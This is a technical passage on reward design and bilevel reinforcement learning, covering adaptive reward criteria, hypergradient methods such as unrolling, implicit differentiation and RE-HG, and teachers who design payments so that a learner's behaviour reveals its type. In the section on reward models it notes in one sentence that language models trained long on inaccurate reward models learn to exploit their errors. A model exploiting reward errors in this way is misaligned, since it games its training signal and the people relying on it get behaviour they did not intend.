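Suppose the learner keeps one number $\theta(s,a)$ for each state and action, chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp\theta(s,a)$, and takes one policy-gradient step of size $\alpha$. Each number then changes by

$$\theta_{\text{new}}(s,a)-\theta(s,a)=\alpha\,d_L(s)\,\pi_L(a\mid s)\,A_R(s,a),$$

where $d_L(s)$ is how often the learner visits $s$, and $A_R(s,a)$ is the advantage of $a$ over the learner's current policy, measured by $R$.

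Let $\phi$ be the parameters of $R$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the teacher's score is

$$\nabla_\phi J(\theta_{\text{new}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(s,a)}\Big|_{\theta_{\text{new}}}\nabla_\phi\,\theta_{\text{new}}(s,a).$$

Devidze and colleagues make one approximation here. They evaluate $\partial J/\partial\theta$ at the old policy instead of the new one, which is accurate if the gradient changes little over the step. At the old policy,

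$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=d_T(s)\,\pi_L(a\mid s)\big(A_T(s,a)-\bar A_T(s)\big),\qquad \bar A_T(s)=\sum_b\pi_L(b\mid s)A_T(s,b).$$

Multiplying the two parts and dropping $\alpha$ gives their criterion:

$$I_h(R)=\sum_s d_T(s)\,d_L(s)\sum_a\pi_L(a\mid s)^2\big(A_T(s,a)-\bar A_T(s)\big)A_{R,h}(s,a).$$

To first order, the update improves the score by $\alpha I_h$, where $h$ is the number of rewards counted in $A_R$. The paper's general definition sums rewards from step 0 to step $h$, which would give two rewards at $h=1$, but its criterion and proof use only the immediate reward at $h=1$. Devidze and colleagues use $h=1$ in practice, where $A_{R,1}(s,a)$ is $R(s,a)$ minus the average reward of the learner's actions in $s$.

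Because of the factor $d_T(s)\,d_L(s)$, rewards in states that the target policy never visits add nothing to the criterion, even if they would help a learner that has strayed there to return.

### Two actions

Take one state with two actions. The teacher's advantages are 0 for the good action and $-1$ for the bad one, $R$ is higher by $d$ for the good action, and the learner takes the good action with probability $p$. Relative to the learner's average, the teacher's advantages are $1-p$ and $-p$, and the designed rewards are $(1-p)d$ and $-pd$. The criterion is therefore

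$$I_1=p^2(1-p)^2d+(1-p)^2p^2d=2p^2(1-p)^2d.$$

This is $0.125d$ for a learner that chooses evenly and $0.0162d$ for one that is already right 90% of the time. The same reward gap has almost eight times the effect when the learner is undecided, so a teacher with many states to cover should put its largest rewards in the states where the learner is still undecided.

The formula is symmetric in $p$, so a learner that is wrong 90% of the time also scores $0.0162d$. This learner has much more to gain, but it rarely tries the good action, so it changes slowly if it learns by policy gradient. A learner that took the action with the highest reward would switch at once. The criterion doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, but its values fit some algorithms better than others.

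With $\alpha=1$ and $d=1$, the approximation gives an improvement of 0.125 for the learner that chooses evenly, close to the actual 0.122. With $d=10$, it gives 1.25, but the actual improvement is 0.493. The learner starts only 0.5 below the best score, so it cannot improve by more than that. Since $I_1$ grows in proportion to $d$, the teacher needs a limit on the size of the rewards.

### Constraints on the designed reward

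A reward that speeds up learning is no use if it teaches the wrong behaviour. Devidze and colleagues therefore require, for every state and action,

$$Q_R^{\pi_T}(s,a)-V_R^{\pi_T}(s)\;\le\;Q_{\bar R}^{\pi_T}(s,a)-V_{\bar R}^{\pi_T}(s).$$

Deviating from the target policy $\pi_T$ must be at least as bad under the designed reward $R$ as under the original reward $\bar R$. If $\pi_T$ is optimal for $\bar R$, the right-hand side is never positive, so $\pi_T$ is optimal for $R$ too. Any action that was strictly worse under $\bar R$ is still strictly worse under $R$, so every optimal policy for $R$ is also optimal for $\bar R$. A policy that is optimal for $\bar R$ may not be optimal for $R$, because the designed reward can make one of two equally good routes better than the other. In the two-action example, the constraint requires $d\ge1$.

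Other constraints keep the reward simple enough for people to understand. The teacher sorts states into a few groups and sets one reward value for each group and action. The criterion and the constraints are linear in the reward, so standard software can find the best reward.

Without these restrictions on form, the teacher's problem would be easy. As with short-sighted planners, shaping $\bar R$ with its optimal value function is enough, because it turns the reward into the advantage. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, notes that this makes learning trivial but attaches a number to nearly every state. Such a reward is hard to read for a student in an educational game or an engineer checking a robot's reward for errors.

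The thesis also describes an earlier method, ExpRD, which designs the reward once, before learning starts, and limits how many states may have a reward. Its criterion compares the target policy's actions with the alternatives over several time horizons, but does not take into account the learner's current behaviour. In one test, the learner moved along a line and had to pick up a key before reaching a goal. The learner failed with the original reward, but learned well when ExpRD put rewards in only 5 of 40 groups of states, including a large one for picking up the key.

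### A convergence theorem

Devidze and colleagues prove that their adaptive rewards bring a learner to the target behaviour in a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of actions. The proof covers a narrow setting in which the problem is finite, the target policy is optimal, and the teacher can set a separate reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ for every state and action, with no other constraints. The learner starts by choosing actions uniformly at random and afterwards always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, breaking ties at random. The criterion, by contrast, is based on a policy-gradient learner.

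In each state, the teacher does best to give a reward of $-R_{\max}$ to actions whose advantage is below the average advantage of the actions the learner still uses, and $R_{\max}$ to the others. The learner then drops the penalised actions, which raises the average, and each further round removes at least one more action until only the best are left.

The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the teacher keeps its earlier penalties. Once the learner has dropped an action, that action's reward no longer affects the criterion, and the rule in the proof would reset it to $R_{\max}$. With two actions, the learner would choose correctly after the first round and at random again after the second. Requiring $d\ge1$, as the constraint on optimal behaviour does in the example above, would prevent this.

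Even with that repair, the theorem shows little about the value of adapting. A teacher free to set every reward could make each one proportional to its action's advantage, and this learner would then finish in one round.

### Experiments with simple rewards

The experiments test the more useful case, in which the reward must be simple. In ROOM, the learner crosses a grid of four rooms to reach a goal. In LINEK, it moves along a chain, picks up a key and then goes to the goal. Only the final action earns the original reward of 10, and episodes last at most 30 steps.

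| | ROOM | LINEK |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a random action | 5% | 10% |
| Groups of states in the designed reward | 10 | 5 |
| Actions | 4 | 3 |
| Flaw in the mixed learners | 50% chance of a poor action at some doorways | 70% chance of a poor action in some states |
| Runs | 40 | 30 |

Devidze and colleagues used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient learner. They compared their method, ExpAdaRD, with the original reward, ExpRD, and a reward that satisfied the constraints but ignored informativeness. They ran the comparison on a single learner that started by choosing evenly among actions, and on a mixed group of learners with five different starting policies.

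The learner reached good behaviour fastest with the adaptive rewards in both tasks. In ROOM the advantage was larger for the mixed group, as we would expect if different learners need different rewards. The original rewards were so sparse that beating them is weak evidence for the method, and the comparison with ExpRD is more informative. The reward may not need to adapt constantly. The main experiments updated it every five episodes, but waiting much longer between updates reduced the variance without affecting overall performance.

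The teacher in these experiments knows the optimal policy and the learner's exact current policy. Educational games are one of the motivating applications, but the experiments involved no people, and a teacher in such a game would have to estimate a student's policy from a few attempts.

### Learning a reward without a teacher

The idea of differentiating through one policy update came from work in which the learner designs its own reward. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, add a learned intrinsic reward $r_\eta$, with parameters $\eta$, to the task's reward. Unlike PGRD, which adjusts the reward of a fixed planner, their method works while the policy itself is learning. With $J_{\text{task}}$ for the expected return on the task alone and $J_{\text{both}}$ for the return including the intrinsic reward, each round does two updates:

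$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J_{\text{both}}(\theta),\qquad \eta'=\eta+\beta\Big(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}J_{\text{task}}(\theta').$$

The policy is trained on both rewards, but the intrinsic reward is updated only to improve task performance. Unlike Devidze and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues evaluate the last gradient at the updated policy. They reuse the first episode instead of collecting a second, and correct for the change in action probabilities.

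The intrinsic reward improved on a standard learner in all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% in nine of them. The comparison favours the intrinsic reward, because its results come from the best of several settings while the standard learner kept its defaults. On five simulated robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps, the method did better than the standard learner on four and worse on one, without tuning for each robot. On three of the five, a policy trained on the intrinsic reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards.

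The method needs no expert, but it can't learn until it gets some reward from the task. Devidze addresses this with ExploRS, which combines a learned reward with exploration bonuses and also works with learners that don't use policy gradients. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the one-step gradient to train a coefficient in the policy's loss function rather than a reward.

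All these methods consider a reward's effect over only one update, so they can miss a reward that helps only later. Differentiating through many updates is possible but takes more computation. The methods also lack strong guarantees. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares 21 methods that add a changing reward to the task's own. None of them both chooses the reward by its measured effect on performance and exactly preserves the optimal policies, though Bahrpeyma doesn't claim that doing both is impossible.

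ExpAdaRD preserves optimal behaviour, but only because the teacher already knows what that behaviour is. The guarantee also applies to each reward separately, and Bahrpeyma, like Devidze and colleagues, regards the effect of frequent reward changes on the stability of learning as an open problem. A reward that preserves the optimum can still do harm during learning. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which ordinary potential-based shaping made learners do substantially worse.

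### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The same issue arises when developers train language models with a reward model. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that an accurate reward model can still teach very slowly. The speed also depends on the reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for the responses the language model is likely to give. As the variance shrinks, the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as long.

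In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models and measured the true reward with another. A perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones with higher variance. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because they included a reward model built to be accurate and uninformative. Over longer training, inaccurate reward models cause trouble because the language model learns to exploit their errors.

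The example with two actions shows why both properties matter. The reward variance there is $p(1-p)d^2$ whether $R$ favours the good action or the bad one, but the criterion $I_1$ is positive in one case and negative in the other. Like Devidze and colleagues, Razin and colleagues conclude that the best reward depends on the current policy. In their experiments, different language models did best with different reward models.

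### Whether faster learning reveals more

Faster learning can help an observer who watches early. Suppose both types start by choosing left or right at the fork with equal probability, so their choices reveal nothing about their type. After one policy-gradient update on their own rewards with a step size of 1, type 1 goes left with probability 0.818 and type 2 with probability 0.622. One visit then gives the observer 0.035 bits about the type. With a step size of 2, the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.731, and a visit gives 0.072 bits, the same as under the final soft-optimal policies at temperature 1.

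But a reward that speeds up learning can make the finished behaviour less revealing. The table shows the effect of adding a reward at the fork to each type's own reward. The gain, $I_1$, is measured by the type's own reward, for a learner that starts by choosing each option with equal probability. The last column is for finished policies at temperature 1.

| Added reward | Type 1: gain from first update | Type 2: gain from first update | Final information (bits) |
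|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for left | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| None | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.072 |
| 2 for right | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.160 |

Adding a reward of 1 for going left doubles type 2's initial progress but cuts the final information by more than half, because both types end up going left almost every time. The best added reward for the observer is 2 for going right, which slows type 1 down and teaches type 2 to take the path it values less.

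The constraint on optimal behaviour rules out that reward. Going left is best for both types, so the constraint allows extra reward for left but none for right. If the learners always take their best action, the observer gets no information from any reward that keeps left best for both types. Shaping can speed up learning without changing what soft-optimal learners reveal once they have finished learning.

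Replacing the reward, as ExpAdaRD does, can be worse for the observer than adding to it. If both types of learner train on the same designed reward, they learn the same policy, and the observer can't tell their original preferences apart. The teacher could design a separate reward for each type, but it would already have to know which type the learner is.

Faster learning also gives methods such as LOGEL, which infer a reward from a learner's successive policies, less evidence to work with. If the types of learner differ in ability rather than preference, good teaching may remove the difference, as when a middling student catches up with a strong one.

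A teacher that wants both results can pursue them one after the other. At the fork, it can first reward going left until both types have learned the task. It can then withdraw that reward and offer 2 for going right, so that each learner's choices come to reveal its type.

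## Gradients for large or unknown learners

The exact gradient for a soft-optimal learner requires a table of action values, a learner that has finished planning, and a teacher that knows the learner's reward. A neural network learner may face too many states to list in a table, and it may not be able to represent the soft-optimal policy. If the learner is still training, its current policy is not yet a best response. A teacher that doesn't know the learner's reward can't compute how the learner would respond to a new offer.

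Let $\theta$ be the weights of the learner's network, $J(\theta,x)$ the learner's objective under the teacher's choice $x$, and $F(x,\theta)$ the teacher's score. If training ends at the weights $\theta^*(x)$, the hypergradient is

$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}+\Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta F.$$

The hard part is $d\theta^*/dx$, the effect of the teacher's choice on the trained weights.

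### Differentiating through training

The most direct method, unrolling, treats training as one long formula and differentiates all of it. If the learner makes the updates $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta_k,x)$, then $D_k=d\theta_k/dx$ starts at zero and follows

$$D_{k+1}=(I+\alpha H_k)\,D_k+\alpha A_k,\qquad H_k=\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J(\theta_k,x),\quad A_k=\nabla^2_{\theta x}J(\theta_k,x).$$

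The matrix of second derivatives $H_k$ is called the Hessian. Zheng and colleagues use the single-update case for intrinsic rewards.

At the fork, the log-odds of going left fully describe the learner's policy. With temperature 1 and the entropy bonus in its objective, a type 1 learner ends at log-odds of $3-x$ and a type 2 learner at $1-x$, so the true derivative with respect to the payment $x$ is $-1$ for both. Suppose both start at log-odds of zero, with no payment and a step size of 1. After one update, the unrolled derivative is $-0.25$ for both. After ten updates, it is $-0.54$ for type 1 and $-0.88$ for type 2. These ten-update values are exact for a learner that stops there. For a learner that keeps training, they understate the effect of a payment, more so for type 1.

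Unrolling also ties the gradient to a particular learning algorithm, which the teacher has to know and be able to differentiate. The gradient is usually computed by working backwards through training, which requires the weights from every update. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) measured the computation and memory used, both of which grew with the number of updates. Their unrolled version worked on a simulated running robot, but they don't recommend it.

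### Implicit differentiation at the end of training

If training has converged, the path it took no longer matters. The learner's gradient is zero at $\theta^*(x)$ and stays zero as $x$ changes, so its total derivative with respect to $x$ is zero too:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}+A=0,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{dF}{dx}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}-A^\top w,\quad\text{where } H^\top w=\nabla_\theta F.$$

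The teacher solves one linear system for $w$, however many payments there are. But a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Gupta and colleagues never write it down. They replace the inverse with a Neumann series,

$$-H^{-1}=\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I+\alpha H)^j,$$

and cut it off after a few terms. Each term needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which standard software computes without forming the matrix. Computation and memory then grow in proportion to the number of weights.

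Cutting off the series after $n$ terms gives the same answer as unrolling $n$ updates from the optimum, so it has a similar weakness. With no payment at the fork, $H$ is $-0.045$ for type 1 and $-0.197$ for type 2. With a step size of 1, the series takes 65 terms to get within 5% of the true derivative for type 1, but 14 for type 2. The more reliably a learner makes a choice, the flatter its objective is around the optimum and the slower the series converges.

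The inverse may not exist. If the learner stores one score for left and another for right, raising both by the same amount leaves its policy unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Gupta and colleagues assume that the inverse exists and add regularisation to make this more likely. Their expression for $H$ also averages over a fixed distribution of trajectories. This suits a learner that trains on stored data, but for one that gathers its own data, the expression omits how the weights affect which trajectories occur.

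The method was tested on combining a task's reward with a designer's hints, which may be bad. In CartPole, where the learner balances a pole and can score up to 500, one hint rewarded the moves of a poor policy. Adding this hint to the task reward gave a score of 9, while the bilevel method scored 476. With a good hint, addition did slightly better, scoring 499 against 487. On the running robot, a penalty for motor effort was quadrupled, and only the implicit and unrolled versions still made progress.

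### Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

In Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, the teacher doesn't differentiate the learner's response at all. It searches over $x$ and a policy $\pi$ together, and pays a penalty for the value that the learner would lose by following $\pi$:

$$\max_{x,\pi}\;F(x,\pi)-\lambda\big[V^*(x)-V^\pi(x)\big].$$

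Here $V^*$ is the most the learner could get and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, not the cost weight from the teacher's original problem. By the envelope theorem, the derivative with respect to payment $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}-\lambda\big(N_k(\pi^*)-N_k(\pi)\big),$$

where $N_k$ is the expected discounted number of times that a policy collects the payment. At each step, the teacher finds an approximately optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the current $x$, computes this gradient, and then adjusts both $x$ and $\pi$. No second derivatives appear.

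The weakness is that $\pi$ may be a policy the learner would not choose. Suppose the payment at the fork is fixed at 2, the objective measures information in nats, and the penalty applies to both types. With $\lambda=1$, type 1 goes left with probability 0.881 and type 2 with probability 0.119 under the best penalised policies. These policies would yield 0.473 bits, but real learners yield only 0.160. With $\lambda=10$, the predicted information falls to 0.175 bits.

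A large penalty weight makes the prediction accurate but forces the teacher to take small steps. Shen and colleagues need a weight of order $1/\delta$ to keep the learner's lost value below $\delta$. They also propose a Bellman penalty, which uses the optimal action values to compare the two policies state by state. For a soft-optimal learner, a weight of order $1/\sqrt\delta$ is enough to achieve the same accuracy on the Bellman penalty's own measure of suboptimality.

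Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, adjust the weight automatically at each step, making it just large enough that the update reduces the learners' lost value at a set rate. Their method allows several best responses but assumes ties break in the teacher's favour. It also gives each learner its own payments, so a teacher trying to discover which type it faces can't use the method unchanged.

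### Sampling the soft-optimal gradient

For a soft-optimal learner, the teacher can avoid both the Hessian and the penalty, because the exact gradient requires only the derivatives of $Q$ and $V$. When $x$ changes only the reward, these derivatives are expected discounted sums of $\nabla_xr$, and the teacher can estimate them by watching the learner.

Thoma and colleagues estimate the discounted sums in the gradient from rollouts of random length, ending each rollout with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. On average, the undiscounted sum over such a rollout equals the discounted sum. The learner may use any algorithm, as long as the mean squared error in its action probabilities is at most $\delta^2$. The resulting bias in the gradient is proportional to $\delta$.

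They tested this in a grid of four rooms, where the learner heads for one of two goals and the teacher wants it to pass through a particular square. The teacher can penalise moves, but these penalties count against its own objective. For one goal, the shortest route already passes through the square, and every method succeeded. For the other, only the sampled gradient steered the learner through the square. The exact gradient got stuck in a local optimum, which the sampled gradient's noisier updates escaped.

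The sampled methods have a practical requirement. As Kusaka and colleagues point out, the estimators of Thoma and colleagues and Yang and colleagues need a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action, or a learner that returns to the same ones repeatedly. Kudo and colleagues (2026) avoid this with the formula

$$\nabla_xF=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}+\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,B(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_xQ(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

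where $\gamma$ is the teacher's discount factor and $B(s,a)$ is how much more the teacher gains from action $a$ than from the learner's average action in $s$. Since $B$ averages to zero in each state, the $\nabla_xV$ term drops out. In exchange, the method needs direct access to the learner's policy and value function.

A neural network may also be unable to represent the soft-optimal policy exactly. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal) replaces $\nabla_xQ$ and $\nabla_xV$ with two functions that an algorithm similar to Q-learning can estimate, using $\nabla_xr$ as the reward. The error depends on how far the network's policy is from the exponential rule applied to its own action values, and on how much the derivatives of the two differ. More data doesn't remove this error, but a more expressive network can.

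### How fast the methods converge

The usual target is a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most $\epsilon$ on average. The table omits logarithmic factors, and all the results assume bounded, smooth rewards and scores.

| Method | Gradient | Outer steps | Samples | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | exact | $\lambda\epsilon^{-1}$ | – | Finite states and actions; accurate inner solutions |
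| Yang and colleagues | exact | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | – | Finite states and actions; soft-optimal learner |
| Thoma and colleagues | sampled | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | – | Finite states and actions; error $\delta$ shrinking with the number of steps |
| Yang and colleagues | sampled | $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | Finite states and actions; simulator that starts anywhere |
| *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | sampled | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | Continuous states allowed; network close to the exponential rule |

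The teacher must cut $\epsilon$ to a quarter to halve the length of the gradient. That takes 16 times as many samples at a rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$ and 128 times as many at $\epsilon^{-3.5}$. These are worst-case growth rates with unstated constants, so we can't use them to determine which method is faster on a given problem.

The previous best sample complexity for continuous states was $\epsilon^{-3}$, from a penalty method by Gaur and colleagues (2025). The method requires the teacher's score to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means the gradient must be large wherever the score is far from its best value. Information objectives can violate this badly. At the fork with a low temperature and no payment, for example, the slope is almost zero even though the score is far below its maximum. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* drops the condition but guarantees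 only a point where the slope is nearly zero, and the fork with no payment is already such a point.

### Learners that are still training

With sampled gradients, stopping the learner early saves computation but biases the result. If the teacher controls the training, Thoma and colleagues can avoid most of the computation without adding bias. They usually stop training early and occasionally let it run much longer. When it runs longer, they take the difference between the gradients at two successive checkpoints and divide it by the probability of choosing that pair. On average, these corrections add up to the gradient after full training. This reduces the expected number of learning steps for a given accuracy from the order of $K2^K$ to the order of $K^2$, but the variance grows in proportion to $K$.

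A different approach uses the partly trained learner as it is. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) defines the teacher's score as an average over the policies that a fixed, random training procedure returns. This average exists even if the learner's problem has many solutions or the learner must also respect a safety constraint.

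To differentiate it, they replace each reward during training with a random one that has the same mean. If rewards lie between $-4$ and 4, for example, a payment of 2 becomes $+8$ with probability 0.625 and $-8$ with probability 0.375. The payment then affects training only through these known probabilities. Let $G$ be the teacher's score for the returned policy, and let $S$ be the sum, over all the random rewards in the run, of the derivatives of their log-probabilities. The gradient is

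$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_xG+(G-c)\,S\big],$$

where $c$ is any constant that doesn't depend on the run. The teacher doesn't have to differentiate the learner's updates, but it must be able to randomise the learner's rewards. The method is also expensive in samples. If the learner's accuracy and the teacher's are both $\epsilon$, Saxena and Aggarwal need on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 256 times as many.

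### When the teacher doesn't know the reward

A teacher that only adds payments can estimate $\partial Q/\partial x_k$ without knowing the learner's reward, by watching how often the learner collects each payment. If the teacher changes the environment instead, the derivative depends on the learner's values:

$$\nabla_xQ(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\,V(s_{t+1})\,\nabla_x\log P_x(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,a_0=a\Big].$$

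Making a state more likely raises the value of the actions that lead there by an amount that depends on how much the learner values the state.

Kusaka and colleagues consider a teacher that sees only the learner's trajectories and infers the reward by IRL. Adding a shaping term with potential $\Phi$ to a reward doesn't change how well it explains the trajectories, but it changes the value function from $V$ to $V-\Phi$. The inferred reward can therefore reproduce the learner's behaviour exactly and still give the wrong gradient.

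In the earlier fork example, the left path leads to a room with one exit, and $\gamma=0.9$. Type 1 gets 3 for turning left, while type 3 gets 3.33 for leaving the room. Suppose the left path reaches the room with probability $x$ and otherwise the episode ends, and the teacher can lower $x$ from its current value of 1. For type 1, the value of going left doesn't depend on $x$. For type 3 it is $3x$, so the derivative is 3. If the learner is type 3 and IRL returns type 1's reward, the teacher will conclude that changing $x$ has no effect.

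Changing $x$ also provides the evidence that corrects the mistake. Kusaka and colleagues assume a linear reward $\omega^\top\phi(s,a)$ with known features $\phi$. Let $\psi_k(s,a)$ be the expected discounted feature totals after taking $a$ in $s$, under the teacher's $k$-th choice. Let $\Sigma_k$ be the covariance of $\psi_k$ over the learner's actions in a state, averaged over the states it visits. Directions in which this covariance is zero make no difference to the learner's choices, so IRL can return any weights $\omega_k$ that satisfy $\Sigma_k(\omega_k-\omega^*)=0$, where $\omega^*$ are the true weights. The teacher combines the estimates by solving

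$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Sigma_k\Big)\bar\omega=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Sigma_k\,\omega_k.$$

The solution fits the learner's behaviour in every environment seen so far. It equals $\omega^*$ if the summed matrix has full rank. If some combination of features gives the same reward everywhere, one less than full rank is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, because it shifts every state's value equally and the changes in transition probabilities add up to zero.

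In the example, the features are turning left and leaving the room, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are now their weights. At $x=1$, IRL can establish only that $\omega_1+0.9\,\omega_2=3$, and it may return $(3,0)$. At $x=0.5$, it establishes that $\omega_1+0.45\,\omega_2=1.5$ and may return $(1.5,0)$. Each estimate gives a gradient of zero, and so does their plain average. The solution to the combined equation satisfies both conditions and is the true reward, $(0,3.33)$.

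This works with noisy data only if the teacher's changes are large enough. An error of 0.01 in the estimated value of going left in the second environment shifts the inferred exit reward by 0.02 if that environment has $x=0.5$, but by 1.1 if it has $x=0.99$. A teacher that takes small steps, or has nearly converged, therefore gains little new information from each update.

The full algorithm, Reward-Estimated Hypergradient (RE-HG), repeats five steps:

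1. Let the learner train in the current environment and record its trajectories.
2. Infer reward weights $\omega_k$ and compute $\Sigma_k$.
3. Combine them with all the earlier estimates.
4. Compute the best response to the combined reward and simulate it.
5. Estimate the gradient with Kudo and colleagues' formula and update the environment.

With finite data, the estimated covariance is usually small but positive in directions where it should be zero. Kusaka and colleagues therefore set each matrix's small eigenvalues to 0 and the others to 1 before combining the estimates.

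### Three tests of the black-box method

Kusaka and colleagues compared RE-HG with an oracle that computes the exact gradient using the learner's reward and the transition probabilities. In all three tasks, the teacher tries to maximise its own return.

The first task is a game with three states. The teacher earns a reward when the learner moves from the first state to the second, and can then force the learner back to repeat the move. But the learner loses a point when it is forced back, so a learner that expects this goes straight to the third state and the teacher earns nothing. RE-HG and the oracle both learned not to force the learner back. A version that ignored the learner's response always did so, and performed much worse.

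In the second task, the teacher sets the insulation and airflow of a building with eight zones, and the learner controls the heating and cooling through four inputs. The learner has no direct control over the most costly zone and can affect it only through heat flowing from its neighbours.

| | Typical gradient norm |
|---|---|
| RE-HG with a single reward estimate | $10^7$ |
| Exact gradient (oracle) | $10^3$ |
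| RE-HG with combined estimates | $10^1$ |

A single estimate produced an overly steep reward and led the teacher to a poor local optimum. The single-estimate version also lacked the eigenvalue cut-off, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from combining estimates.

RE-HG also earned more than the oracle here, because its inferred reward was smoother than the learner's true reward, not because its gradient was more accurate. The true reward is so steep that the part of the exact gradient that passes through the learner's response is much larger than the other parts, and the oracle got stuck in a local optimum. The smoother reward kept the parts in better balance. The oracle still earned less after changes to its learning rate, clipping of its gradient or scaling down of the dominant part. This advantage is specific to a steep problem, and Kusaka and colleagues don't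 claim that the method has it in general.

In the third task, the learner tries to hold a moving system at one point while the teacher tries to make it oscillate around another. RE-HG did about as well as the oracle, and its gradients pointed in almost the same direction as the oracle's for most of training. Each result comes from only three to five runs.

The theory assumes that the learner responds optimally and that the reward is linear in known features. The convergence result for noisy estimates also assumes that the environments are fixed in advance and the estimates are independent, but the algorithm chooses each environment based on what it has already inferred. RE-HG doesn't require knowing the reward, but it still needs a model or simulator of the environment to compute the learner's best response. RE-HG also assumes one learner throughout, so if the learner's type changes between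 rounds, the combined equation mixes different rewards.

### From returns to information

In the tests above, Thoma and colleagues, Kusaka and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Wei, Han and Fu optimised a return or a measure of welfare, in some cases minus the cost of intervening. None of them used information about a learner's type as the teacher's objective. Wei, Shi and colleagues did use an information objective when they designed gridworld payments to separate types, but they worked with exact policies for a small, fully known set of types.

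Shen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also learned rewards from preferences between pairs of trajectories, with an outer objective of predicting those preferences. In the Atari game BeamRider, Yang and colleagues reached a score of about 8,460, compared with 6,125 for a standard method that learns the reward and the policy separately. But their reward predicted only about 54% of preferences, compared with 85% for the standard method. A reward that trains a learner well can therefore describe the preferences poorly.

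The learners in these tests played Atari games, controlled simulated robots or moved around small environments, and none was a language model. However, Shen and colleagues point out that for single-choice episodes with the usual RLHF penalty for drifting from a reference policy, the bilevel preference problem has almost the same loss as direct preference optimisation.

The sampled soft-optimal gradient can serve an information objective with a small change. Yang and colleagues weight each trajectory by the teacher's loss. If we weight it by the log of the observer's belief in the true type instead, the earlier formula for mutual information becomes

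$$\frac{\partial I(T;Y)}{\partial x_k}=\frac1\tau\sum_ip(i)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho\mid i}\Big[\log_2p(i\mid y)\sum_t\Big(\frac{\partial Q_i(s_t,a_t)}{\partial x_k}-\frac{\partial V_i(s_t)}{\partial x_k}\Big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is what the observer sees of trajectory $\rho$. The teacher needs simulated trajectories from every type before it can take a step, because the belief $p(i\mid y)$ depends on how all of them behave.

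When the learners are large networks and the sensors are noisy, computing that belief exactly may be impractical. The teacher could train a classifier to guess the type from $y$ and use its probabilities. If the teacher measures the classifier's log loss on fresh trajectories, the loss is on average at least the true remaining uncertainty, so on average the teacher may underestimate the information but won't overestimate it. The underestimate can be large. At the fork with a payment of 2, a classifier that is 90% confident after every turn, when it should be 73% confident, gives an estimate of $-0.005$ bits instead of 0.160. The teacher would also have to retrain the classifier as the payments change, because they affect how strongly a left turn indicates the learner's type.

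## Demonstrations and legible behaviour

Reward design makes a learner's behaviour reveal a goal that the learner has no particular reason to show. An agent that wants others to know its goal can choose revealing actions without added rewards. Examples include a person demonstrating a task to a robot and the maker of a self-driving car whose passengers need to predict what the car will do. When a teacher demonstrates a task, the learner is also the observer.

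### Why the best behaviour can be a poor lesson

IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator performs the task as well as possible, as if nobody were learning from the demonstration. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that even a fully cooperative demonstrator should sometimes depart from this behaviour. In its model, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. The human therefore gains from teaching and the robot from learning, without a separate reward for teaching or learning.

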